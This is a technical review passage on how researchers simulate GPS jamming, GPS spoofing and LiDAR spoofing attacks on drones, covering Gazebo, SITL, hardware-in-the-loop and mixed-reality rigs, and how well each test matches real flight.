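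A later study, *Single and Multiple UAV Cyber-Attack Simulation and Performance Evaluation* (Javaid, Sun and Alam, 2015), simulated jamming with attack nodes that sent noise to every drone in turn. After about five seconds, every drone was losing more than 90% of its packets. These packets carried communications, not GPS signals, so the result is weak evidence about navigation. A drone can often follow a stored route by GPS after losing its data link, and jamming its GPS may leave the link to its operator intact.

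The Toledo group later added a satellite-navigation module called GNSSim, which the survey *Application Specific Drone Simulators* (2019) describes. Javaid, Jahan and Sun (2017), in *Analysis of Global Positioning System-based attacks*, used UAVSim to study how GPS spoofing and jamming affect navigation, and proposed a way to detect and counter spoofing. They called a software testbed clearly the best choice, as long as it models the environment and the system's components correctly. This is hard to do for GPS spoofing because the testbed has to model the GPS receiver correctly too.

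The group argued for simulation largely on the basis of cost. In *UAVNet Simulation in UAVSim*, Javaid, Sun and Alam (2014) timed the program on the kind of computers that a university laboratory already owns. A 300-second scenario with 20 attack nodes took less than an hour to run. Adding one attacker lengthened a run about as much as adding 100 ordinary drones, because attackers generated most of the traffic.

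A simulation that takes an hour to cover five minutes of flight runs twelve times slower than real time. This is acceptable when the whole test is software, because each part can be paused until the others catch up. A HITL rig includes a real autopilot board, which cannot be paused this way, so it could not use a simulation this slow.

### Jamming by leaving messages out

Gazebo doesn't simulate radio noise, so testers usually simulate GPS jamming there by withholding data. *ROS2-Based Simulation Framework for Cyberphysical Security Analysis of UAVs* (Patil, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source framework that does this with Gazebo and ROS2, the successor to ROS. Its jammer changes how often messages appear and alters ROS2's quality-of-service settings, which control, for example, whether the system resends a message that fails to arrive. The jammer works on any kind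 of message, and users can switch it on by hand or set it to start at a particular time or place.

Withholding messages is such a general method that it leaves out what is particular to GPS, and it models a broken cable better than it models interference. A receiver that loses its satellites usually keeps sending messages, marked as having no valid position. Under weaker interference, its quality figures may worsen first, and an autopilot can react to these warnings before the position disappears.

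With a learned policy, the effect of a missing message depends on the program that prepares the network's input. Suppose a drone is flying at 5 m/s towards a wall 8 m away when its LiDAR messages stop for one second. If the program keeps the last scan, the network's input still places the wall 8 m away at the end of that second, when it is 3 m away. If the program replaces the missing scan with an empty one, the network may respond as if the space ahead were open. Readers cannot tell which input the network received if a report states only that the LiDAR "was jammed".

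The framework of Patil and colleagues includes attack models for the IMU, GPS and camera, but none for LiDAR. Users can add false obstacles to Gazebo's virtual world, which is a reasonable test of a planner but a poor imitation of LiDAR spoofing. Every simulated sensor that can detect such an obstacle will detect it, whereas a laser aimed at the LiDAR would leave the camera's view of the path clear. The obstacle also stays in place as the drone flies past.

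*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026), the newest example, switched off all real and simulated satellite positioning. It simulated the Phoenix, a 0.65 kg twin-motor drone that takes off vertically, flown by ArduPilot in the JSBSim flight-physics simulator. A separate navigation program started from a known location and estimated the drone's movement from its IMU, magnetometer, barometer and airspeed sensor. The controller, which was not a learned policy, compared up to nine possible commands about ten times a second and chose the one with the lowest calculated penalty.

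In early November 2026, the simulated drone flew a 2,385 m route near Boulder, Colorado, three times. Amiri required it to land within 25 m of the destination. It missed by 21.61 m on the first flight, 7.27 m on the second and 31.62 m on the third, so the third failed. Conditions differed between flights, and the results don't show why the third miss was the largest.

The third flight shows how such a failure looks from on board. After about 401 seconds, the navigation program placed the drone 0.5 m from its destination, when it was 24 m away. The drone then descended, landed and switched off its motors as planned. In 95% of cases, the system's short-term predictions had been within about 1.3 cm of its own later estimates. The true position error, however, exceeded 26.9 m in the worst 5% of cases. Software that checked only for disagreement between the predictions and estimates would have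 found almost nothing wrong. The error was found because the simulator also recorded the true position, which the navigation program did not receive.

Amiri gives interference and spoofing as reasons for the work, but states that the study did not test radio jamming or spoofing. The Phoenix never had GPS, and it stood still for a minute before each flight to calibrate its other sensors. A jammed drone, by contrast, loses GPS in mid-air, after its filter has been using it. When a position comes back, the filter must accept or reject it. Switching GPS off before take-off tests neither the loss nor the return, and a policy trained with GPS could have trouble with both.

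The simulation also ran with artificial gyroscope drift turned off, which probably kept the position error smaller than it would be on real hardware. The simulated battery monitor reached zero during the third flight, but the drone kept flying.

### Is a false message spoofing?

All of these studies ran in software, without a real receiver, LiDAR or autopilot board. The PX4 and ArduPilot work used standard SITL testing, while UAVSim represents the drones with models. None of the studies aimed to test a learned policy.

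Drone researchers often loosely call forging a GPS message "spoofing", but it doesn't meet the FAA's definition, which concerns signals. A false message reproduces the effect of a successful attack without testing whether the attack would succeed, because it skips the receiver's response to a false signal.

Testers can put arbitrary values in false messages. They can shift a drone's reported position by 500 m in one message or report solid walls all around it, but a crash under those conditions is little evidence of what a real attacker could do. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) used a stricter method in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*. They simulated attacks on software that locates a vehicle by matching successive LiDAR scans, and based the simulated attacker's abilities on indoor and outdoor experiments with physical equipment.

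Some simulations also assume the drone's reaction. In one by Patil and colleagues, a program reads the IMU data, calculates what a spoofing attack would do and sends velocity commands to make the simulated drone move accordingly. To make their IMU model more realistic, they allow for onboard filters that limit the damage and for an attacker who can reach the sensor only now and then. This kind of simulation is useful for studying how a known disturbance would affect a mission, but it can't show how a new controller would respond to the false data, because the tester has already written the response.

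A false message is a much better model of an intruder in the drone's software. The malicious programs in the Gazebo and Cork studies do what such an intruder could do, at the same place in the system. *Investigating Data Injection and Localization Spoofing in ROS2 Mobile Robotics* (2026) treats false position data as a problem of data integrity between programs and proposes countermeasures for that problem.

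A test can assess only defences against the attack it represents. Requiring programs to prove their identity before they publish stops a malicious program from posing as the GPS receiver. This doesn't stop a radio spoofer, because the genuine receiver then sends the false position itself. SemperFi, the receiver defence that looks for a hidden second signal, would not detect a program that altered the position after it left the receiver. A study that stops forged messages and reports a defence against "GPS spoofing" may have tested only protection against malicious programs.

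### What the cheap test can answer

The usual argument for message-level testing is practical. Patil and colleagues cite the cost of hardware and tightening rules on research with real drones, and want simulation to replace hardware tests or limit them to those strictly necessary. A simulated crash damages no equipment, and a tester can repeat the same flight with one value changed. This matters especially for a learned policy, because its designers cannot predict its reactions from written rules and may need thousands of flights to map them. Speed could still be a problem, since the same team lists poor computational performance as Gazebo's main limitation. Their framework has a faster mode without Gazebo, but the built-in drone in that mode flies in idealised conditions under a conventional controller.

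A stronger reason than cost for using false messages is that the estimator receives only messages. If a simulator sends it the same messages as a spoofed receiver would, with the same timing and quality figures, the estimator and everything after it will respond in the same way, as long as the rest of the simulation is accurate. Engineers can therefore find errors in a failsafe without a radio transmitter, and can test whether the filter rejects a sudden jump, how long it waits before a reset and what the controller does next.

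It is hard to know which false messages to send. A crash after a false message reveals a weakness in the software, but does not show how an outsider could trigger it.
If the drone copes, the test is evidence that it can withstand radio spoofing only to the extent that the tester tried the messages a real receiver would produce when spoofed. Testers who invent messages are likely to miss some of these, such as a position that stays plausible while the reported accuracy slowly gets worse.

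Recordings of real receivers under attack could supply the false messages. In normal flight, a recorded GPS track is a poor substitute for a live receiver because the recorded positions don't respond when the simulated drone turns. But a receiver that has locked onto false signals doesn't follow the drone's movements either, as the flights at White Sands showed. While the receiver is locked onto those signals, a replayed recording may be more realistic than a simulated sensor that adds a fixed error to the true position. The recording stops being realistic once the spoofer's operator starts reacting to the drone or the receiver finds the genuine signals again.

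## Real autopilots flying on simulated sensors

A simulator can send false messages to a real autopilot board as well as to a software copy of one. The real board has to handle them with the memory, drivers and timing it would have in flight. Researchers have done this in two ways. In a bench test, the board sends its motor commands to a simulated aircraft, and the simulator has to replace every sensor because the board itself is not moving. In a mixed-reality test, the drone's own motion sensors measure real motion, so the simulator may need to supply only GPS.

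### Attacks on a bench

Goppert, Shull and colleagues at Purdue University ran attacks on a test bed with a PX4 autopilot, which they described in *Software/Hardware-in-the-Loop Analysis of Cyberattacks on Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2014). The test bed could run an attack entirely in software or with the real autopilot board in the loop. *Analysis of Cyberattacks on UASs in Simulation*, a poster by Yantek, Goppert and colleagues from the same group, says that adding the board lets researchers test the implementation of a control system as well as its design.

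The group assumed that an intruder had already entered the autopilot through a flaw in its firmware. In *Analysis of Cyberattacks on Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Shull (2013) first defined failure, then ran attacks of different sizes and combinations in both kinds of simulation. The definition matters because an aircraft 5 m off its route may be safe over a field but hit a tree at the edge of a wood.

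In one run with the board, Yantek and colleagues added a constant to the measured longitude. Their screenshots show the aircraft's estimated and actual positions separated by that offset. The false reading still changed as the aircraft moved, so this test preserved the feedback loop that the false signals at White Sands had broken.

The group also changed settings in pairs and measured the time until the aircraft failed. Extra GPS noise combined with a changed velocity gain, a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to velocity errors, produced one of the shortest times. Only someone with access to the software could change the gain, so the result is weak evidence about GPS interference alone. It also would not apply to a learned policy that replaces the velocity loop, because such a policy has no velocity gain. Time to failure could still be used to test such a policy, since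 a tester can measure it without knowing how the controller works.

### How closely a bench matches flight

A bench result applies to real flight only if the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one. Coopmans, Podhradský and Hoffer checked this in their 2015 paper, *Software- and Hardware-in-the-Loop Verification of Flight Dynamics Model*, which involved no attacks. Their group at Utah State University put the Minion, a 4.1 kg aeroplane running Paparazzi, another open-source autopilot, through the same manoeuvres in SITL, in HITL and outdoors.

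They calculated the forces on the aeroplane from the shape of its wings and tail. A pilot then flew the simulated version by hand, and they adjusted the uncertain values until it responded as the pilot expected from experience. They then tuned the autopilot in SITL, repeated the flight with the real board and finally flew outdoors in a 6 m/s wind, although the bench simulation had included no wind.

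The three flights agreed to within 10%, which Coopmans and colleagues considered accurate enough for tuning control loops and testing additions to the autopilot. On a figure-of-eight course, the bench and the real aeroplane had similar timing for about 120 seconds, until the real one finished a turn sooner, which the team attributed to wind.

They do not say what the 10% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the figure of eight's extent, which was about 400 m along one axis, the error could be 40 m. An error that large would matter for a drone flying between buildings, but hardly for an aeroplane photographing fields.

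Even a mediocre model would probably agree well with real flight in these tests, because the autopilot steered towards the same waypoints in all three flights and its feedback loops brought the simulated or real aircraft back whenever it strayed. Coopmans and colleagues recognised part of this problem and compared positions over time as well as path shapes, because two aircraft can follow the same path at different speeds. A GPS attack removes much of the correction because the controller steers by the false position. Nothing then pulls the true path back to the plan, and small errors in the model can add up. Agreement within 10% in normal flight therefore does not imply the same agreement under attack.

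The board can also differ from the software copy. Coopmans and colleagues point out that the board cannot wait for a late reading, runs drivers that the copy leaves out, and may round numbers differently.

Siemens engineers ran into the timing problem with a more elaborate rig, described in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Framework for the Evaluation of Autonomous Flight Functions* (Pla Guerrero, Hegde and colleagues, 2024). A Pixhawk board running PX4 sent throttle commands to a detailed model of an existing drone, based on the drone's design drawings and tests of its motors and propellers. The model returned simulated inertial, barometer, compass and GPS readings. A second program created camera images of Toulouse and London.

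The main challenge was producing flight data at the rates the controller required, according to Siemens' *HiL and realistic environment simulations for your UAV*. To keep the flight model running in real time, the engineers switched off its gusts and turbulence. They also generated the camera images after each flight by replaying the recorded path. The flight model exchanged data with the rest of the rig ten times a second. A drone turning at 100 degrees a second rotates 10 degrees between updates, which could seriously handicap a network that commands the motors directly, as Hegre and colleagues' does.

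Pla Guerrero and colleagues compared the simulated route with the planned one, not with a real flight, and they tested no attack. On a course around the Tower of London, the simulated drone stayed close to its waypoints, with small deviations at two of them. This confirms that the board and the model worked together, but not that the real drone would have flown the same way.

Their other comparison was of position estimates from camera images, which a drone might fall back on when it loses GPS. The software tracked visual features from one image to the next to work out how the camera had moved. In clear weather over London, its estimate ended 20 m from the simulated drone's true position. Heavy rain and fog made the estimates much worse. The engineers traced some of the error to the software, which overestimated how fast the drone was turning. The rest came from the simulator, which made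 the ground flicker and buildings pop into view, causing errors on straight stretches. A jamming test on such a rig could make losing GPS look more dangerous than it is, because flaws in the simulated images would make the fallback less accurate. The camera estimates never reached the controller, so the flights could not show how the drone would behave when relying on them.

### A real drone in a virtual city

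Ten years after the bench study, the Purdue laboratory replaced the simulated aircraft with a real one. *MIXED-SENSE*, by Pant, Lin and colleagues (2024), describes a system in which a drone flies in a large hall while its autopilot receives GPS readings from a virtual city. FlightGoggles, an earlier system they call the closest to theirs, simulates cameras and distance sensors for real drones but not GPS.

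The hall covers 20,000 square feet (about 1,860 m²) and has a 30-foot ceiling. Sixty cameras measure the drone's position and attitude. The system sends these measurements to Gazebo, the simulator used in many of the software studies, where a digital copy of the drone makes the same movements among virtual buildings. A simulated GPS receiver on the copy calculates the position that a real receiver would report there. The system sends this position over Wi-Fi to the real drone, whose PX4 state estimator combines it with readings from the onboard inertial sensors. The controller moves the drone, the cameras record the movement, and the cycle repeats.

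The false data enters as a sensor message, as in the Gazebo studies, but PX4 checks it against inertial readings from a real drone. In a software simulation, those readings come from the same physics program as the true position, plus any noise the tester has added. On this drone, they contain real vibration and reflect real aerodynamics and a draining battery. The plausibility check therefore compares the false position with a prediction that has realistic uncertainty.

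The city can also contain virtual drones, each flown by its own copy of PX4, so a tester could send a misled real drone towards another aircraft without risking a second real drone. But virtual buildings and wind exert no force on the real drone. The size of the hall also limits speed. If the hall were square, each side would be about 43 m long, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would cross it in just over four seconds.

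### Signals that bounce off buildings

In a city, the simulated receiver has to account for reflections. When a building blocks the direct path from a satellite, the receiver may still pick up a signal that has bounced off another building. The reflected signal travels farther, so the satellite seems farther away than it is. *An Open-Source Gazebo Plugin for GNSS Multipath Signal Emulation* (Pant, Yang and colleagues, 2022) models this effect by adapting the code that Gazebo uses to simulate LiDAR beams.

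For each satellite, the program traces two straight lines from the drone, one towards the satellite and one in the direction from which a reflected signal would arrive. If nothing blocks the direct line, the program assumes that reflections cause no error. If a building blocks it and the second line meets a wall, the program treats the signal as reflected. If a building blocks the direct line and there is no wall to reflect the signal, the receiver loses that satellite. For a reflected signal, the program calculates

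added distance = d × (1 + cos 2θ)

where d is the distance from the drone to the wall along the reflected path and θ is the satellite's height above the horizon, as an angle. With a wall 20 m away, the signal from a satellite at 30 degrees travels an extra 30 m, and the signal from one at 60 degrees an extra 10 m.

The program adds this distance to the true one, along with a clock error and random noise, and solves for the position as a real receiver would. The noise drifts and returns towards an average instead of changing independently between readings, because earlier studies had found that real GNSS errors behave more like this. The program publishes the position, the number of visible satellites and a measure of how well their arrangement in the sky fixes a position.

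To run in real time, the model follows only one reflection per signal and assumes that the wall squarely faces the signal. It also leaves out the effect of receiving the direct signal and a reflection together, which happens often in real receivers and can distort the measurement even when nothing blocks the satellite.

Pant and colleagues checked the program against a recording from a commercial receiver carried through Hong Kong. The simulated noise closely resembled the real noise, and the program identified the parts of the city where reflections were a problem. It also lost its position near tall buildings, as the real receiver did. The exact positions differed, which the team attributes to extra filtering inside the commercial receiver. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean the simulation omits filtering that would also change how a false position develops when an attack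 begins.

*An Open-Source Mixed-Reality Simulation Environment for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Cybersecurity* (Yang, Pant and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to a virtual Purdue campus and maps where tall buildings would disturb GPS. Such a map could help a tester distinguish the effects of an attack from the GPS errors that buildings normally cause.

### Matching a real receiver's delay

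Every reading in MIXED-SENSE reaches the drone late, because the system has to track the drone, simulate the receiver and send the result. Real GPS readings are late too, so PX4 has a setting for the receiver's expected delay, which its filter uses to compensate when it merges readings from different sensors. If the actual delay differs from the setting, the filter matches each position to the wrong moment.

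Pant and colleagues therefore measured the delay of each stage during a two-minute experiment:

| Stage | Average delay | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the drone | 6.02 ms | ± 0.88 ms |
| Simulating the receiver | 16.01 ms | ± 4.45 ms |
| Sending the result over Wi-Fi | 4.62 ms | ± 0.98 ms |
| Sum of the averages | 26.65 ms | |
| Measured from end to end | 27.42 ms | ± 4.11 ms |

The sum falls 0.77 ms short of the measured total, a small gap compared with the variation. PX4's settings give 100 ms as the delay of a typical receiver, so the team held each reading back for a further 73 ms:

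27.42 ms + 73 ms = 100.42 ms

The correction matters most when the drone is moving fast. Without it, the filter would treat a 27 ms old reading as if it were 100 ms old. At 5 m/s, the drone travels almost 0.4 m in the 73 ms difference, so the filter would register a false GPS error of that size. The error would disappear at a hover, so a tester who checked the rig only with a hovering drone could miss it and later blame an attack for an error the rig had caused.

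The method works only if the simulated sensor has less delay than the real one, because the rig can hold a reading back but cannot deliver one before the cameras have seen the drone move. If the real sensor's delay were 20 ms, the rig's readings would arrive 7 ms too late. The rig would then have to predict where the drone was about to be, and any mistake in the prediction would become a sensor error. GPS is easily slow enough for the method to work. Inertial sensors are far faster, so the real ones have to stay on board, which also makes the test more realistic. A simulated camera or LiDAR must also have less delay than the real one, but detailed scenes take time to compute, so the Siemens engineers generated their images after the flight.

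Pant and colleagues aimed to match the whole pattern of a real receiver's delays, but adding a constant corrects only the average. The simulated delay still varies by about 4 ms, which may or may not match a real receiver. At 5 m/s, that variation corresponds to about 2 cm of travel, which is negligible next to ordinary GPS error. The 100 ms figure is less certain because the team took it from PX4's settings instead of measuring it on a receiver. They leave a fuller analysis of the delays to later work.

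### A crash and a recovery

With the timing set, the team emulated a replay attack on a drone flying autonomously between waypoints. They added a second drone to the virtual city, close to the first one's digital copy, and assumed that the second drone carried a receiver and a transmitter and rebroadcast the satellite signals it picked up. They chose a replay attack because earlier studies had shown that it can work even against Galileo's authenticated messages, since the rebroadcast message is genuine and only its timing is wrong.

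The real drone accepted the false positions, drifted off its route and crashed without triggering a fail-safe. This attack ran to the end, whereas a safety pilot had cut short the one at White Sands. Nobody transmitted a false signal, so no bystander's GPS was at risk.

A second demonstration tested a defence. Four ordinary cameras around the hall, separate from the sixty that tracked the drone for the simulator, stood in for the traffic cameras or radar that a city might provide. Software recognised the drone in the images and estimated its position. A detection program compared this estimate with the drone's own measurements, allowing for the different times and rates at which they arrived. When the program detected the attack, it began sending the camera-based estimate to PX4 as an additional position source, and the drone corrected its path.

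PX4 merged the camera position with the false GPS position rather than switching entirely to the cameras, so the quality of the recovery depends on how much weight the filter gives each. If it weighted them equally and they disagreed by 4 m, the estimate would settle about 2 m from the truth. The defence assumes that an attacker cannot interfere with the cameras or their link to the drone. Within those assumptions, the rig suits the defence well because it can supply the positions that the detector compares.

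### How much of the test was real

Pant and colleagues describe their system as "high-fidelity" and criticise existing methods for falling short of that. They have a good case compared with a software simulation, because the drone's aerodynamics, motors, vibration and inertial sensors were real, and a real board ran the estimator. Their 2014 bench could not provide this, and they also fault it for lacking realistic scenes and sensors.

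MIXED-SENSE makes the same criticism of controlled over-the-air spoofing tests, citing the chamber experiments of Sathaye and colleagues. But those experiments tested the radio link more realistically than MIXED-SENSE did. In the chamber, a commercial receiver had to process false signals, and the result showed whether it accepted them. MIXED-SENSE used no radio signal, and its simulator assumed that the receiver would accept a false one. As in the Gazebo studies, the crash shows what the drone did with a particular series of false positions, but not whether a transmitter could have produced them.

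There is also little evidence, since the team attacked one type of drone and demonstrated one crash and one recovery. They did not report how often the attack succeeded, nor did they run it in SITL to see whether that cheaper test would have predicted the crash. The comparison would show how much the real aircraft added to the result, and it would be easy to make because the simulator already runs copies of PX4 for its virtual drones.

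The drone flew under PX4's conventional controller, but little in the data path depends on which controller is used. Hegre's and Tayar's teams, which have flown learned controllers under tracking cameras, could run a test like Purdue's. They would need to put a simulated receiver between the cameras and the autopilot, match its delay, fly each route without an attack first, and accept that some drones would break.

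## LiDAR attacks on real sensors and their simulation

Unlike a GPS receiver, which outputs one position, a LiDAR outputs thousands of distances, and an attack usually changes only some of them. Researchers have measured which distances change by firing lasers into real sensors, nearly all of them made for cars. These measurements are the best available guide for simulating LiDAR attacks.

### False points and missing points

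In these experiments, the attacker sends false data to the sensor as laser pulses. If a false pulse is brighter than the real reflection, the sensor calculates the distance from the false pulse's arrival time. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 m. The sensor takes the point's direction from where its own beam was pointing, so the attacker can move the point nearer or farther along that beam but not sideways.

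According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), the first experiment to make an object disappear used a strong continuous beam to blind the sensor, hiding a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reported a more practical way to hide real obstacles, by making their points appear so close to the sensor that it discarded them. Attacks that add false points injected about 10 in 2017 and 200 by 2020. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, enough to form the shape of a car or a person.

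It now looks risky to assume that an attack on one LiDAR will work on another of similar design. Almost all the earlier work used a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, and *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) argued that attacks on it would extend to a higher-resolution model because the two designs were similar. Sato and colleagues have since studied nine LiDARs. Of the seven whose results they compare, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could place false points in a shape of their choosing. They could not do this on the larger, related VLP-32c because it fires two beams at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

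Newer sensors have features that stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and these also hinder attackers. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will leave. Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable pattern of pulses. On sensors with randomized timing, false points landed at scattered distances, with a typical error between 1.5 m and 110 m depending on the model. On a Livox Horizon, more than 19,000 points scattered and the shape of the room was no longer visible. A Hesai XT32, which uses fingerprinting, accepted only 113 false points. An Ouster OS1-32 accepted 28, but this is weak evidence about its protections because the team had no laser of the right wavelength.

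The team then applied the measured errors to recorded driving scenes and passed the results to neural networks that detect cars. A false car fooled five network designs in 80% to 100% of cases, but timing randomization cut the average to between 16% and 34%. Training data mattered at least as much. Among networks of one design, the version trained on a dataset called nuScenes reported the false car every time at every level of randomization, while the version used in Baidu's Apollo driving software did so in 10% of cases on average. Two learned flight policies with the same architecture could differ as widely, so testing one would not show much about the other.

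Removing points proved easier than adding a convincing shape because it needs no precise timing. The attack moves each real point to a random distance along its beam. Outdoors, it made five real vehicles undetectable to Apollo's network for more than ten seconds. In this report's terms, the attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as almost random noise, with too little structure left to recover the scene. The alternative, as its title indicates, is to work from the full waveform, the sensor's record of incoming light over time. A simulator that produces only finished points could not test such a defence, just as a false GPS message cannot test SemperFi.

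### Hitting a moving target

Until recently, LiDAR spoofing tests took place in laboratories or at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) reports attacks on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from up to 110 m away. The attacks were meant to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane. With a Livox Horizon LiDAR on the roof, they succeeded in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is about its braking distance at 60 km/h. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every case between 10 and 40 m.

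The evidence is weaker for the Hesai AT128, a newer sensor with fingerprinting. The team used a modified attack and reported its success rate at each distance, along with how often the detector worked normally:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |

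At the shortest of these distances, the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time with or without the attack, so that figure doesn't show that the attack worked half the time. The team attributes the drop to scans in which its equipment failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, which may be right, but these figures can't confirm it.

In a separate closed-loop test, the open-source driving program Autoware.ai controlled a small vehicle. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at about 5 km/h after the attack removed the car's LiDAR points, and at speeds up to 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The test involved no learned controller, and the software detected obstacles with a conventional method that groups nearby points rather than a learned detector.

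LiDAR attacks can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) when the robot builds the map as it goes. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 m on ground vehicles with three localization programs. Places with many distinctive surfaces are harder to attack because the remaining true points keep the match accurate. In 2026, the same group's *D-SLAMSpoof* reported much better success in such places by changing the false points over time. It also introduced a defence that compares the LiDAR's motion estimate with one from inertial sensors. Many drones could use this defence because they already carry those sensors.

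The built-in protections do not stop every attack. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to cause position errors of up to 6.03 m with the AT128. Because the mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses, they carry the correct fingerprint. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors created phantom obstacles or hid real ones from a car moving at under 8 km/h. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light, and could add points, remove them or switch the sensor off.

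### The missing drone experiment

No comparable result seems to exist for a LiDAR on a flying drone. Almost all the LiDAR attacks in the 2022 review of sensor spoofing by Xu and colleagues were on cars outdoors. The closest flight result is for drones that sense depth with cameras. MSUToday (2022), Michigan State University's news site, reports that researchers used light from dozens of yards away to make quadcopters misjudge where an obstacle was, and could influence which way the drones moved. The cameras calculate distance from images rather than from the timing of a laser pulse, so the result does not carry over to LiDAR.

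The road tests are also hard to apply to drones because they assumed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known, constant height, so the equipment only had to aim from side to side. A drone also climbs, descends and tilts. A drone climbing at 2 m/s would cross a beam 10 cm wide in 0.05 seconds, which is half a scan for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. A hovering drone would be a much easier target, as it was for GPS spoofing at White Sands.

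### What a simulated attack should respect

A program that writes arbitrary distances into a point cloud can do things that no laser has done to a real sensor, such as moving every point at once. Sato and colleagues give a more realistic model, in which each false point is

false point = intended point + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) × beam direction

Here e₁ is the error from timing randomization, e₂ is a separate error for each point, and e₃ is an error shared by all points in a scan. On the VLP-16, e₁ is zero, e₂ is typically about 10 cm and e₃ about 35 cm. A false wall that shifts by 35 cm between scans a tenth of a second apart appears to move at 3.5 m/s, so software that tracks moving obstacles could react differently to it than to a steady wall. The choice of error model can decide the result, since an earlier model, which moved points sideways and vertically as well as along the line of travel,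 gave success rates that differed from those of the measured model by about 70% on average.

The size of the affected area matters as much as the errors. In the 2025 tests, Sato and colleagues removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, even on fingerprinted sensors. That area would cover about 16 directions for the learned policy that takes LiDAR distances in 3,200 directions 4.5 degrees apart. The widest injection on the VLP-16, at just over 100 degrees across, would cover about 150. A test that corrupts all 3,200 is worth running, but it should be labeled a test of total sensor failure.

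The sensor's field of view also limits where an attacker can place a laser. The VLP-16 LiDAR covers 15 degrees above and below the horizon when level. On a drone hovering level at 50 m, its lowest beams would reach flat ground about 187 m away, so a laser on the ground any closer would be outside its view. This limit changes whenever the drone tilts, so a simulator has to recalculate it throughout the flight.

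An accurate sensor model is not enough to predict how the policy will respond to an attack. The 3,200-direction policy receives only the nearest distance in each direction. If a removal attack scatters ten points in one direction uniformly at random between 0 and 100 m, the chance that at least one lands within the 10 m the policy responds to is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attack that hid cars from a detector would then add false obstacles in open air for this drone. Whether the attack mainly hides real obstacles or adds false ones depends on the encoding, which is a reason to test the whole chain from sensor to policy.

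### Simulating the beams

Test rigs usually produce LiDAR data by ray casting, as Gazebo does. For each beam, a program draws a line from the sensor into a virtual scene and finds the first surface it meets. Scenes generally consist of triangles. If the sensor is at p, the beam points along the unit vector d, and a triangle lies in a plane through the point a with perpendicular n, the beam meets that plane at the distance

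r = n · (a − p) / (n · d)

The program checks whether the meeting point lies inside the triangle, repeats this for the other triangles, and keeps the smallest positive r.

Ray casting can also simulate LiDAR for a real drone, as long as the rig knows where the drone is. Lepej, Santamaria-Navarro and Solà (2017), in *A flexible hardware-in-the-loop architecture for UAVs*, did this at the robotics institute IRI in Barcelona. A real drone flew autonomously among simulated obstacles while motion-capture cameras tracked it and a program simulated a 3D LiDAR mounted underneath. The researchers wanted to prepare for exploring dense forests without crashing drones into trees. They did not study attacks, but a tester could add them by altering the simulated scan before the planner or policy receives it. This would combine real flight with false LiDAR data, much as MIXED-SENSE does with GPS.

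Folk, in *Real-Time LiDAR Simulation*, describes a similar tool for a palm-sized quadrotor that can carry about 20 g, while a typical navigation LiDAR weighs about 500 g. The cameras also track the obstacles, so people or other drones can move through the scene. A tester can change the field of view, range, resolution and noise during a flight, and could enter several of the limits above as settings. But a drone large enough to carry the real sensor would accelerate and brake differently, so a near miss by the small drone is weak evidence of the large one's safety margin. Tracking errors also distort the simulated scan. If the cameras misjudge the drone's heading by one degree, a wall edge 10 m away shifts sideways by about 17 cm, a shift that a laser attack could not cause.

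Other tools produce recordings instead of live data. In *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments*, Phadke, Dipto and Rana (2025) used the robot simulator CoppeliaSim to drive a virtual car through a city and store its LiDAR scans, camera images and true positions. They suggest adding false points to such data to evaluate defences, but did not carry out an attack. Stored scans are well suited to testing a detector, which only has to label each one, but they cannot properly test a controller because the next scan is the same whether or not it brakes. The scans also lack realistic noise, and Phadke et al. warn that algorithms trained or tested on clean data can fail on a real sensor. A detector could score well on these scans by flagging any noise as an attack.

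### A real LiDAR on a desk

Using a real LiDAR to avoid these shortcomings can create another problem, because the sensor doesn't move with the simulated drone. *HITL Setup with Real Livox LiDAR*, a question on PX4's discussion forum, describes a test with a Pixhawk board in HITL mode and a Livox Mid-360 on the desk beside it. The simulated drone took off and flew around while the LiDAR kept measuring the same room. The user asked how to give PX4 the position that software calculated from the LiDAR when the sensor never moved. The thread closed without an answer.

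Suppose the desk is 2 m from a wall, and the simulated drone flies 5 m towards it. The LiDAR still reports 2 m. Mapping software adds that distance to the drone's simulated position, so it first places the wall 2 m from the starting point and eventually 7 m from it. It also maps false walls in between, some of which the drone has already flown through. A learned policy that uses the distances directly would receive the same input as if an obstacle were flying ahead of the drone at the same speed.

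The position estimate is also wrong. Software that calculates motion from the LiDAR shows that the drone has moved 0 m, while the simulated GPS shows 5 m. If PX4's filter weighted the two equally, it would place the drone at 2.5 m. If it used only the LiDAR, the controller would keep flying the drone forward because the estimated distance to its target would never shrink. This would be the same broken feedback loop as at White Sands, but without an attacker. Any spoofing test on this rig would start with a position error larger than many attacks cause.

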